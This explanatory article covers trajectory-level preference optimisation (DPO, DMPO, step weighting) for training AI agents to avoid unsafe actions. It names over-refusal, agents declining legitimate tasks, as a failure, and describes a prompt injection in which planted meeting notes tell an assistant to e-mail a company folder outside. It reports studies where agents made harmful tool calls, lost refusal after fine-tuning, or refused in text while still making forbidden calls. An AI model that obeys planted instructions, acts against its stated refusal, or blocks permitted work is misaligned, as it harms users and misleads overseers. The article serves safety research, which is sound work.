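# Trajectory-level preference optimisation for teaching agents to refuse unsafe actions

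## Agents, action sequences and learning from preferences

Trajectory-level preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between whole sequences of actions, whereas older methods compare single answers. The trainer takes two records of the same task, marks one as better, and adjusts the model to make the better record more probable and the worse one less probable. In safety work, the better record is usually one where the model declined or avoided a harmful action that it took in the other.

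Interest in the method comes from the use of language models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools or operating an interface over several steps. A person normally reads a chatbot's text before anything happens, but an agent can move files, send e-mail, run code or place an order, and its mistakes take effect as it makes them. An agent may also behave well for nineteen steps and leak a company's records on the twentieth, so training has to show where a sequence went wrong, not only that it did. Researchers want to know whether such training makes agents safer and whether the agents can still do ordinary work well afterwards.

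### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant with file and e-mail tools to sort the documents in a shared folder by project, delete duplicates and report back. The assistant lists the folder's forty files and opens a few to see which project they belong to. One of them, a page of meeting notes, contains an instruction for any AI assistant to send the whole folder to an address outside the company. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the agent reads and meant to redirect it. The assistant can now attach the folder to an e-mail, carry on sorting, or stop and ask the user.

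A step is one decision of the agent: what it writes and the action it takes, given everything it has seen so far. What comes back from a tool (the file names, the text of the notes) is an observation. The trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and steps from the request to the end of the task. If $x$ is the request, $o_t$ the observation before step $t$ and $a_t$ the step itself, the trajectory is

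$$\tau = (x, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_T, a_T).$$

The model produces only the $a_t$. Everything else comes from the user, the tools and, in this case, whoever planted the line in the notes.

Most steps in this trajectory don't affect safety, such as whether the assistant sorts the invoices before the contracts. The step just after it opens the notes decides whether the trajectory is safe. Such a step is called a pivotal step; papers also call it a key action, safety-critical step, critical step or divergence point. Pivotal steps can be hard to identify. If the assistant had first packed the folder into an archive and mailed the archive four steps later, people could reasonably disagree about which of the two steps was the bad one.

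### Three ways of being safe, and how to count them

If the user had instead asked the assistant to send a colleague's private files to a stranger, the safe response would be to refuse at the start. If the assistant discovers halfway through the task that the "duplicates" are the only copies of the payroll records, it should stop and check. In the original example, with the injected line in the notes, the request is legitimate, and the best outcome is a tidy folder and no e-mail to the outside address. An assistant that refused to tidy the folder at all would leak nothing, but it would also be useless, which is one reason for the objection that refusal is the wrong target for agents.

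Refusing at the start, stopping partway and finishing while avoiding the hazard are separate skills, and studies often report only one of them. Five measures recur:

| Measure | Counted over | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Harmful requests | The agent declines the request or stops the task |
| Over-refusal rate | Legitimate requests | The agent declines anyway |
| Attack success rate | Attempts to make the agent act unsafely | The attempt succeeds |
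| Task completion rate | Legitimate tasks | The agent finishes the task |
| Safe success rate | All tasks in the test | The agent finishes without breaking a safety condition |

An agent can fail at a harmful task through incompetence as well as refusal, so refusal and attack success rates do not add up to 100%, and a low attack success rate is hard to interpret by itself. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), the Command R model made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. The low rate reflected less tool use overall rather than caution, as the model also made a call on only 40% of benign requests, against 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

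AgentHarm (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024), the benchmark that comes up most often in this literature, tests agents against openly malicious users. It has 110 base tasks in 11 categories of harm, such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and 440 tasks including variants that leave out details or add a hint about which tool to call first. Each task requires two to eight different simulated tools. Each harmful task also has a benign counterpart on the same topic. For example, one harmful task asks the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport, while its counterpart asks the agent to find the UK consular office's website and report a lost passport. The benign tasks give a baseline for competence and show whether a model that refuses harmful requests also refuses harmless ones on the same topic.

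Scoring relies mostly on handwritten checks, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order or sent the e-mail to the right address, and allows partial credit. An LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs, is used only for narrow points such as whether an e-mail requests a passport. A separate judge checks all the agent's messages for refusals, because some agents refuse only after several tool calls.

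AgentHarm's original results concern models that are now two years old, but its tasks are still in use. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) runs 101 of its matched pairs on newer models such as GPT-5.4-nano. AgentHarm has two limitations here. The harm is explicit in the user's request, so the benchmark mainly tests refusal at the start and doesn't show much about how a model would handle the line in the meeting notes. Some harmful tasks also come with different tools from their benign twins, such as a dark-web search instead of an ordinary search engine, so a model could tell the two apart by the tools alone.

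### Why refusal learned in chat may not carry over

Developers have mostly taught models to refuse by training them on conversations. From these, a model learns partly to judge requests and partly to begin its answer with "I can't". An agent's output has a different form, and the model may never have seen a refusal in that form. The folder example is harder still because the user asked for nothing harmful, so a model that has only learned to judge requests has no reason to refuse.

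The measurements mostly support this worry. Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote 76 of their tasks as chat questions that need no tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat versions and 50.0% of the agent versions. The gap was smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused 95.5% and 88.6% respectively. But the chat questions only resembled the original tasks, so some of the gap could come from the wording.

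Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, avoided that problem by keeping AgentHarm's requests fixed and changing the context in stages, for eight open-weight models. A system prompt that encouraged tool use made little difference when no tools were available. Showing the models the relevant tools, while still telling them to answer in words, lowered refusal by 6.4 to 38.9 percentage points in the cleaner of two versions of that condition. When the models were explicitly told to make the call, the total drop was between 15.5 points (Gemma-4-12B) and 84.4 points (Llama-3.1-8B, from 94.1% to 9.6%). Because the largest figures include the effect of telling the model to act, the drop from visible tools alone is the fairer number for most purposes. Rodríguez and colleagues could still detect from the models' internal activations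 whether a request was harmful, but refusal required a much stronger signal of harm when tools were present.

Gupta and colleagues measured a narrower quantity, the share of harmful requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call once the model had tools. For five models, this share ranged from 10% to 52%. Safety reminders in the system prompt helped some models much more than others (Gemma-3-27B went from 25% to 3%, Qwen3-14B from 63% to 39%). The chat prompts and the prompts with tools are again imperfectly matched, because only the latter named specific tools.

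Larger commercial models show a related failure. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found runs in which the model refused in its text but still made the forbidden tool call. This happened in 219 runs even when the prompt included safety reminders, or roughly one in twenty of the 4,536 jailbreak runs planned under that prompt. They score the refusal on the final message, after the tool calls have ended, and in most of their test domains any call to a data-access tool counts as forbidden. In some of these runs, the model may therefore have looked up the records and then declined to pass them on, which is still a failure but a milder one than exporting them.

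However, some evidence suggests that training models to refuse in chat can also reduce harmful tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a paper on how models decide whether to call a tool, reports a small pilot that fine-tuned models on plain-text refusals and then checked their tool calls. In three combinations of model and training recipe, harmful calls fell and the tested benign behaviour stayed intact. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of benign calls fell to 80.7%. The pilot used a single random seed, so this evidence is weak, but it is enough to rule out the claim that chat refusal never transfers to tool calls.

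### What ordinary agent training does to refusal

Turning a chat model into a good agent usually takes further training on demonstrations of completed tasks, which can make the model less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, published at the AAAI conference. They tested models before and after fine-tuning them on demonstrations of harmless web browsing or harmless coding, with no adversarial examples in the data. Three open models went through both kinds of training, and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash went through only the coding kind.

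For harmful tasks they used WebDojo, their own set of simulated websites on which the agent might be told to buy drugs or post abuse, and RedCode-Exec, a collection of requests to run dangerous code. For legitimate tasks they used WebArena-Lite (web browsing) and MINT-ALFWorld (text-simulated household tasks, which the agent solves by writing code). All figures are percentages, before and after fine-tuning.

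| Model and training | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 32.88 → 64.38 | 26.03 → 6.85 | 2.42 → 22.42 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 20.55 → 54.79 | 4.11 → 4.11 | 5.45 → 16.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 49.32 → 60.27 | 2.74 → 10.96 | 3.03 → 7.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43.38 → 66.06 | 15.17 → 2.60 | 71.77 → 71.77 |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 63.29 → 72.39 | 13.70 → 1.48 | 22.58 → 72.58 |
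| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58.33 → 86.02 | 6.02 → 3.10 | 70.16 → 85.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30.09 → 41.96 | 40.05 → 37.01 | 41.12 → 70.16 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.23 → 77.82 | 19.86 → 3.15 | 50.80 → 83.87 |

Harmful compliance rose in all eight comparisons, by 9 to 34 points. Refusal fell in six of them, but on the web tasks it did not change for GLM and rose for Qwen. The WebDojo percentages are out of 73 tasks, so Qwen's rise was from two refusals to eight.

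Part of the increase in compliance must come from greater competence. A Llama model that completes 2% of legitimate web tasks will also fail at many harmful ones, and training that makes it more capable will raise both completion rates. The Llama coding agent is the best counterexample, since its completion rate on legitimate tasks did not change while its refusals nearly vanished. That comparison needs some caution, though, because another table in the paper lists the same agent's completion rate as 84.3%. The study also has no control group trained on something other than agent tasks, so the damage may come from fine-tuning in general. In earlier work that Hahm and colleagues cite, models became more harmful after training on mathematics.

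According to the appendix of the preprint that Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, the prompt for the web agents includes the advice to "try your best not to reject user's demand". The prompt didn't change during training, so it can't explain the change by itself, but it probably lowers the refusal rates both before and after.

The first words of the output suggest what the training did. Given an instruction to buy cocaine, the original Llama model had about a 77% probability of starting its reply with "I" (as in "I can't"). After web training, it had a 99% probability of starting with the symbol that opens a line of agent code. When Hahm and colleagues forced the trained agent to start every reply with "I can't", it refused every harmful WebDojo task, but it completed only 10.3% of the legitimate web tasks, down from 22.4%, and 46.8% of the household tasks, down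 from 84.3%. A high refusal rate is therefore easy to achieve if performance on legitimate tasks is ignored. Longer opening sentences chosen by automatic search gave a much better trade-off, raising refusal by an average of 66.2% on web tasks and 44.6% on coding tasks with a 1.8% loss in task performance. Any training method claimed to make agents safer without loss needs to do better than this simple alternative.

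### Learning from a pair of responses

Demonstrations show a model what to do. A preference pair, which consists of two outputs with one marked as better, also shows it what not to do. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains a model on such pairs directly. For single responses, the loss rests on one quantity, the change in a response's log-probability since training began. Call it $h_\theta$:

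$$h_\theta(x,y) = \log p_{\text{now}} - \log p_{\text{start}},\qquad p_{\text{now}}=\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\quad p_{\text{start}}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The loss compares its value for the two responses in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response (the "winner") and $y_l$ the dispreferred one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
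- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before the training.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference policy. A larger $\beta$ means a tighter hold.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

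The quantity $h_\theta$ compares the model with its former self: has this response become more likely or less likely since training began? Rafailov and colleagues show that $\beta$ times $h_\theta$ behaves like a reward. They start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise a reward without straying too far from the reference policy. The best policy for a given reward $r$ has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives

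$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and is hopeless to compute. Fortunately it depends only on the prompt. They then assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between the rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is the loss above. The method therefore needs no separate reward model.

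Each training update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, with a larger weight on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so $h_\theta$ is zero for both responses and every pair gets a weight of $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowered that of the other by 5. The preferred response's $h_\theta$ is then higher by 1, and the weight drops to $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$. If both log-probabilities had moved by the same amounts in the wrong directions, the weight would be 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

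In the folder example, $x$ could be everything the assistant has seen up to and including the meeting notes, $y_w$ the decision to keep sorting, and $y_l$ the e-mail to the outside address. Trajectory-level DPO instead replaces each response with a whole trajectory. Rafailov and colleagues tested their method on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, so their results don't show how well either version works for agents.

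The main alternative is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The attempt's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$, is the number of standard deviations by which its reward lies above or below the group's average. The update makes above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how much the model can change. *CriticSearch* (2025), which applies GRPO to an agent that uses a search engine, leaves the text of the search results out of the update, so that the model learns only from what it wrote. In basic GRPO, every word the model wrote in one attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the pivotal step or to a routine one such as sorting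 invoices.

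## Theory: where a whole-trajectory loss puts its signal

In both trajectory-level DPO and basic GRPO, one verdict on a finished run sets the size of the update for every step in that run. The algebra behind this also shows where a trainer can intervene to give the pivotal step more weight.

### A trajectory's probability as a sum over steps

Let $s_t$ be everything the agent has seen just before step $t$: the request, the earlier observations and steps, and the latest observation. The probability of a trajectory is a product with two kinds of factor:

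$$\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(o_t\mid x,o_{<t},a_{<t})\;\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The factors $P$ belong to the environment. They give the chance that the folder lists these forty files, or that the notes contain this text, and they are the same for the model in training and for the reference policy. Dividing one policy's probability by the other's removes them, and taking logarithms leaves a sum over the agent's own steps:

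$$h_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t,\qquad h_t=\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

In code, the trainer gets the same result by masking, or summing log-probabilities only over the tokens (word pieces) that the agent wrote. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) does this for single actions. Without the mask, training on the folder example would also teach the assistant to predict the planted instruction in the meeting notes.

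Putting this sum into the DPO loss gives trajectory-level DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta M)\big],\qquad M=\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}h_t^w-\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}h_t^l.$$

The superscripts mark the preferred and dispreferred runs, which may have different lengths $T_w$ and $T_l$. In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) justify the loss by treating the whole trajectory as one long answer. The normalising sum $Z$ from Rafailov and colleagues' derivation then depends only on the request, which both runs share, so it cancels as it does for single responses. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this form of DPO to safety, using pairs of whole runs with different safety scores.

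### One coefficient for every step

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}}=-\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)-\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)\Big].$$

The factor in front depends only on $M$, the total for the pair, so the decision to mail out the folder and the decision to sort the invoices first get the same factor. Truong and colleagues call this the method's main weakness.

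However, equal coefficients do not produce equal changes, because the gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores shrinks as the action's probability approaches 1. A routine step that the model already takes with probability 0.99 barely changes, while one at 0.3 changes a lot. The unweighted loss therefore affects uncertain steps more than its equal coefficients suggest. These steps are often unimportant, such as choosing which of two files to open first. If the model starts with a 0.99 probability of sending the e-mail, the loss initially does little to lower that probability.

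If both runs begin with the same steps and observations, the terms for those steps cancel between the two sums. At the first step where the runs differ, the loss then compares two actions in exactly the same context. This is the cleanest comparison in the pair, and the only one that a branch pair keeps.

After the two runs diverge, their terms in the loss no longer cancel. Suppose the assistant files the twelfth document in both runs, after ignoring the planted instruction in the safe run and after mailing the folder to a stranger in the unsafe one. Training makes the filing more likely in the safe run and less likely in the unsafe run, although it is the right thing to do in both. Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *SDPO* for social dialogues, where error-free turns in a losing conversation count as bad outputs. Training also reinforces any mistakes in the safe run, such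 as a clumsy renaming of a file.

Two runs recorded separately from the beginning rarely share more than a step or two, since a different file order or a reworded thought is enough to make them diverge. Even their pivotal steps have different contexts. Over many pairs, the updates to routine steps may roughly average out, but only if routine steps are equally common in the preferred and rejected runs. In safety data they often aren't. A run that refuses can end after two steps, while its harmful partner goes on for ten, most of them ordinary tool calls. Lowering the probability of all ten could make the model more reluctant to use tools, which is one plausible cause of over-refusal.

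### ETO, DMPO and the partition function

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) introduced exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO) in *Trial and Error*. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the trainer pairs each failed trajectory with a successful one. DPO updates the agent on these pairs, with the successful trajectory as the preferred one, and the agent then explores again. Earlier methods of this kind had trained only on expert successes. The ETO loss, which Ma and colleagues write out, is the unweighted sum above.

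In the same year, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that DPO's derivation fails over many turns, and proposed a replacement called DMPO. Both works study task success in simulated shopping, school science and household chores, not safety.

The objection concerns $Z$, the partition function, which cancels for single responses only because both answer the same prompt. Applied to every turn, the same derivation leaves

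$$\beta\sum_t\log Z(s_t^w)-\beta\sum_t\log Z(s_t^l),$$

and the two runs pass through different states, so the terms do not match.

This seems to contradict the derivation by Truong and colleagues, but the two can be reconciled. Let $V(s)$ be the most that an agent can expect to earn from state $s$ onwards, after subtracting the penalty for departing from the reference policy, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the same quantity once it has chosen action $a$, before the penalty for that choice. The best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

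$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t).$$

If each action fully determines what the agent sees next, $Q(s_t,a_t)$ equals the immediate reward plus $V(s_{t+1})$. When $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$ is summed over the run, the values at neighbouring steps cancel, leaving the total reward minus $V$ at the start. Both runs share that starting value, so the unweighted loss is exact. If the environment is partly random, the sum also leaves a remainder due to chance. A run in which the search engine happened not to return the poisoned page would then be credited for caution. Shi and colleagues' objection therefore matters for agents on live websites, but much less for agents using simulated tools that always return the same text.

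Shi and colleagues get rid of $Z(s)$ by moving the penalty. Instead of holding the policy close to the reference at each state, they hold its occupancy measure close, meaning how often the agent reaches a given state and takes a given action there, with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each later step. This produces a single constant $Z$ for all states. Runs of different lengths still contain different numbers of copies of it, so they also divide each run's sum by its total discount. What comes out is the trajectory-level loss with a weight on each step:

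$$w_t=\frac{\gamma^{\,t-1}-\gamma^{\,T}}{1-\gamma^{\,T}}.$$

The weight is 1 at the first step and falls from there. In a ten-step run with $\gamma=0.9$, the fifth step gets 0.47, the eighth 0.20 and the last 0.06. The weight falls because reaching a late state depends on all the earlier actions, so an early action counts again at each later step. Even as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights still fall in a straight line from 1 to $1/T$. Emphasis on early steps suits an agent that should refuse the opening request, but an agent that meets an injected instruction at step eight needs more weight on the later steps.

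The gains over ETO were modest. With Llama-2-7B, DMPO scored 0.701 on the shopping task against ETO's 0.698. On the science tasks, it scored 0.724 against 0.685 on familiar types of task and 0.617 against 0.611 on unfamiliar ones. Both methods clearly beat imitation of experts alone, which scored 0.631, 0.568 and 0.560 on the same three measures. In a second experiment, where the dispreferred runs were full of repeated actions and meaningless words, DMPO beat unweighted DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.025, but lost by 0.041 in one of the other two. The best $\gamma$ on the shopping task was small for these noisy runs and larger for clean ones, which suggests that the discount helps partly by giving little weight to the late gibberish in failed runs. Ma and colleagues tested ETO and DMPO on social dialogue with Llama-3.1-8B and found no advantage for the discount, with average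 scores of 5.45 and 5.43 respectively.

The theory has gaps as well. Shi and colleagues concede that a language agent may be unable to reach the optimum in their derivation, because each new state contains the whole history, but they call the loss a good approximation. Ma and colleagues object that DMPO applies the discount twice and divides by length without proof. They instead cut segments of equal length from the two runs, so that both have the same number of copies of $Z$. Their derivation also looks incomplete, because substituting the occupancy measure back into their sum gives later turns lower weights, whereas their published loss weights all turns equally.

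Their experiment with segment lengths is more informative. When both segments were the same length, the agent's goal score out of 10 was 8.40 for three turns, 8.34 for five and 7.95 for one. When the preferred segment was longer, the score was 7.77 (three turns against one) or 8.07 (five against three). When the dispreferred segment was longer, in the same two combinations, training collapsed and the agent could no longer hold a conversation. Ma and colleagues take the results for unequal segments as support for their theory. A simpler explanation for the collapse is that when a loss has more terms to push down than up, the fastest way to reduce it is to make the model's ordinary output less probable. In safety pairs the dispreferred segment is often the longer one, since refusals tend to be short. But unequal lengths do not always cause collapse. A version that used all the turns after the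 mistake, whatever their number, trained normally and scored 8.19.

### Step weights and the folder example

DMPO is one case of a more general loss, in which each step has its own weight $w_t$, fixed before training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{w}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta M_w)\big],\qquad M_w=\sum_t w_t^w h_t^w-\sum_t w_t^l h_t^l.$$

The gradient has the same form as before, but the coefficient now differs between steps:

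$$c_t=\beta\,w_t\,\sigma(-\beta M_w).$$

A step's weight multiplies that step's own term and also changes the total $M_w$, which affects every step in the pair.

Suppose the trainer has two separately recorded ten-step runs of the folder task, one safe and one in which the assistant mails the folder out. Matching the steps by number, call $h_t^w-h_t^l$ the margin at step $t$. Partway through training, the nine routine steps each have a margin of +0.5. The pivotal step has a margin of −1.0, so the e-mail has become about 2.7 times more probable relative to the safe action than it was at the start. This can happen even though the pair itself pushes the other way, because all steps share the model's parameters. Training that makes tool calls more likely in general, for instance, also makes this one more likely. With $\beta=0.1$:

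| | Equal weights | Weight 5 on the pivotal step |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of margins | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Loss | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Coefficient of the pivotal step | 0.041 | 0.256 |
| Coefficient of each routine step | 0.041 | 0.051 |

With equal weights, the loss has fallen from its starting value of 0.69 and the model ranks the pair correctly. The pair would look nearly learned in a training log. But the progress comes entirely from routine steps, and the assistant is now more likely to leak the folder. With the weight, the loss is above its starting value and the pivotal step's coefficient is six times larger.

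The weight of 5 works here because it exceeds 4.5, the sum of the routine margins. If those margins had grown to +5 each, the unweighted coefficient would be 0.0012, and a weight of 5 would raise it only to 0.009. A fixed weight inside the sum can delay the point at which routine steps hide the pivotal one, but cannot prevent it.

Truong and colleagues avoid this masking by matching similar states from the two runs, applying a separate DPO comparison to each match and averaging the results. A large margin in one place then cannot cancel an error elsewhere. In the folder example, the pivotal step would still get only about a tenth of the signal. The matching could also miss that step, because it favours states where the agent chose the same action with the same tool. A "carry on sorting" step from the safe run might be matched with one from the unsafe run, leaving the e-mail out of every comparison.

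### Seven choices of weight

The table gives a formula for each common choice and the share of the total weight that choice puts on the pivotal step in a ten-step run where the eighth step is pivotal.

| Weight | Formula | Share on the pivotal step | What the trainer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $w_t=1$ | 10% | Nothing further |
| Length-normalised | $w_t=1/T$ | 10% | The run's length |
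| Discounted by position | $w_t=(\gamma^{t-1}-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma^T)$ | 4% at $\gamma=0.9$ | The length and a value for $\gamma$ |
| Multiplied on labelled steps | $w_t=\lambda$ if labelled, otherwise 1 | 36% at $\lambda=5$ | Which steps are pivotal |
| Balanced between classes of step | $w_t=T/(C\,n_{c(t)})$ | 50% with two classes | The class of every step |
| Zero everywhere except one step | $w_t=1$ if $t=k$, otherwise 0 | 100% | The single step $k$ |
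| Estimated from returns | $w_t\propto\lvert\hat Q(s_t,a_t)-\hat V(s_t)\rvert$ | Depends on the estimates | Outcomes of extra runs from each step |

In the fifth row, $C$ is the number of classes and $n_{c(t)}$ is the number of steps in the same class as step $t$. Hats mark estimates.

Length normalisation stops a long run from outweighing a short one, but it also stops shared opening steps from cancelling, because they are divided by a different length in each run. If a three-step refusal and a ten-step harmful run share their first two steps, each of those steps gets a net weight of $1/3-1/10$, or +0.23, so training reinforces it whether or not it was good. With DMPO's weights at $\gamma=0.9$, the second shared step gets −0.22 instead, so training discourages it, again regardless of whether it was good.

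Length also matters within a single step, because $h_t$ sums over tokens and a long e-mail has more tokens than a short refusal. Chen and Yuille divide $\beta$ by the square root of the longer action's token count. For a 400-token e-mail, this divides $\beta$ by 20.

Balancing the classes addresses the rarity of dangerous steps. In *StepSafe* (2026), for example, 85% of the step-level targets are "continue". The weights can also change during training. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a variant of GRPO to train a model that reviews an agent's actions, and gives more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the model currently classifies less accurately.

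Chen and Yuille's method is an example of the sixth row. Each of their pairs contrasts an expert's action with a wrong action that the model in training generates at the same point, so the contexts match and later steps cannot add noise. The drawback is that no single pair contains a behaviour spread over several steps.

Estimates from returns can in principle find pivotal steps without labels. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) let the reference agent finish the task several times from a given point and average the final rewards, $\hat r=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}R(\tau^{(j)})$, where $M$ is here the number of extra runs. They use these averages to filter pairs and order them by difficulty, but the averages could also serve as weights. They warn that single-step estimates are noisy when there are few extra runs. With five runs and a success rate of one half,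 the standard error is 0.22. Few runs can also easily miss rare harms. If an injected instruction succeeds in 5% of continuations, five runs will miss it 77% of the time.

### What weights do to the optimal policy

Step weights preserve DPO's link with an optimal policy as long as $w_t$ depends only on the situation $s_t$, not on what the agent then does. The derivation with $Q$ and $V$ then still holds with a penalty of $\beta w_t$ in place of $\beta$, again provided that actions determine what follows. The weighted loss is the exact DPO loss for a slightly different problem, in which the penalty for departing from the reference policy varies from step to step.

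Surprisingly, a weight of 5 on the pivotal step holds the policy five times as tightly to the reference model at that step. Suppose the safe run's reward is higher by 2 and the pivotal step accounts for all of the difference. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin at that step must reach 20 under equal weights, but only 4 under a weight of 5. The weight makes the policy at that step change faster at first but stop changing sooner. A margin of 4 still multiplies the odds in favour of the safe action by 55, and trainers usually stop well before any optimum, so the faster start probably matters more in practice.

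The link fails if the weight depends on the action or the outcome. This happens, for example, when a labeller gives the outgoing e-mail a weight of 5 in the unsafe run but leaves the corresponding step of the safe run at 1. The link also fails if weights depend on the run's final length, as they do in length normalisation and DMPO's discount. The resulting loss may still train well, but there is no guarantee about which policy it favours. If a step's weight is zero, the agent in the implied problem incurs no penalty for changing its behaviour at that step, but the pair contains no information about how it should behave there.

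### What weighting cannot do

Before a loss can give the pivotal step more weight, a person or model has to find that step. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o locate the mistake in losing conversations, and three of the researchers independently checked 40 of its choices. On average, they judged 27.3 correct, 10.7 ambiguous and 2.0 wrong. Agents that call tools may leave clearer evidence than negotiators do, but some cases will still be ambiguous. If the assistant packs the folder into an archive at step four and mails it at step eight, weighting only step eight does little to discourage creating the archive.

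Weighting also cannot add a safe response that is missing from the data. If the preferred run is safe only because the assistant never opened the meeting notes, putting a weight of 5 on its eighth step trains the assistant to sort, but still gives it no example of what to do after reading the planted instruction.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected runs, so it can fall while the safe action becomes less probable, as long as the unsafe action's probability falls faster. The lost probability may go to a third option, such as needless refusal. A larger weight strengthens this downward push. Chen and Yuille add an ordinary imitation loss on the expert's action to keep its probability up. It would also help to include pairs in which the risky-looking action is the right one. For example, if the user has asked the assistant to send the folder to the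 company's outside accountant, the preferred run sends it. Without such pairs, heavy weights on refusals may only teach the assistant that sending files is bad.

### The argument from offline reinforcement learning

Haroon and Fleming (2026) argue in *Certified Safety Curation* that reweighting individual decisions can fail to produce safe trajectories even if the weights come from exact values. They study offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed log of past behaviour. Their tasks involve simulated robots, and a run is unsafe if its accumulated cost exceeds a budget. They compare weighted cloning, which imitates every logged action but gives more weight to those that look safer, with trajectory selection, which keeps only the runs that look safe as a whole and imitates them without weights.

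Their Proposition 4 uses a corridor of $T$ steps. At each step the agent can act safely or riskily, and one risky action makes the run unsafe. The agent knows only which step it has reached and has no memory of its own actions. A fraction $q$ of the logged runs comes from an expert who is always safe. The others come from a policy that acts safely with probability $p_s$ at each step, independently. The overall frequency of safe actions at any step is then $\bar p=q+(1-q)p_s$. If the weights favour safe actions over risky ones by a ratio $W$, cloning produces a policy that acts safely at each step with probability

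$$p'=\frac{\bar pW}{\bar pW+1-\bar p},$$

and finishes the corridor safely with probability $(p')^T$. Weights that depend only on the state cannot tell the two actions apart, because both lead to the same next state, so $W=1$. With other weights, the ratio needed for a given level of safety grows in proportion to $T$. Trajectory selection only needs the log to contain at least one fully safe run.

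Haroon and Fleming use $q=0.2$ and $p_s=0.7$ in a simulation. With those values, unweighted cloning gets through ten steps safely 6% of the time, although 22% of the logged runs are safe. A ratio of 20, the largest weight their main weighted-cloning setup allows, raises the chance of staying safe to 86% over ten steps, but over a thousand steps the chance is practically zero. A 99% chance of staying safe would require a ratio of about 314 for ten steps and 31,400 for a thousand.

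They then tested weighted cloning on nine simulated tasks, with oracle values computed from the true costs in place of a value function learned from comparisons of short clips. Their results give the following counts of tasks on which average cost stayed within budget:

| Training | Tasks within budget, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Weights from the true cost of each step | 2 |
| Weights from the true discounted future cost | 1 |
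| Weights from true future cost, scored separately for each action | 5 |
| Weights from the learned value | 7 |
| Imitation of the truly safe runs only | 8 |

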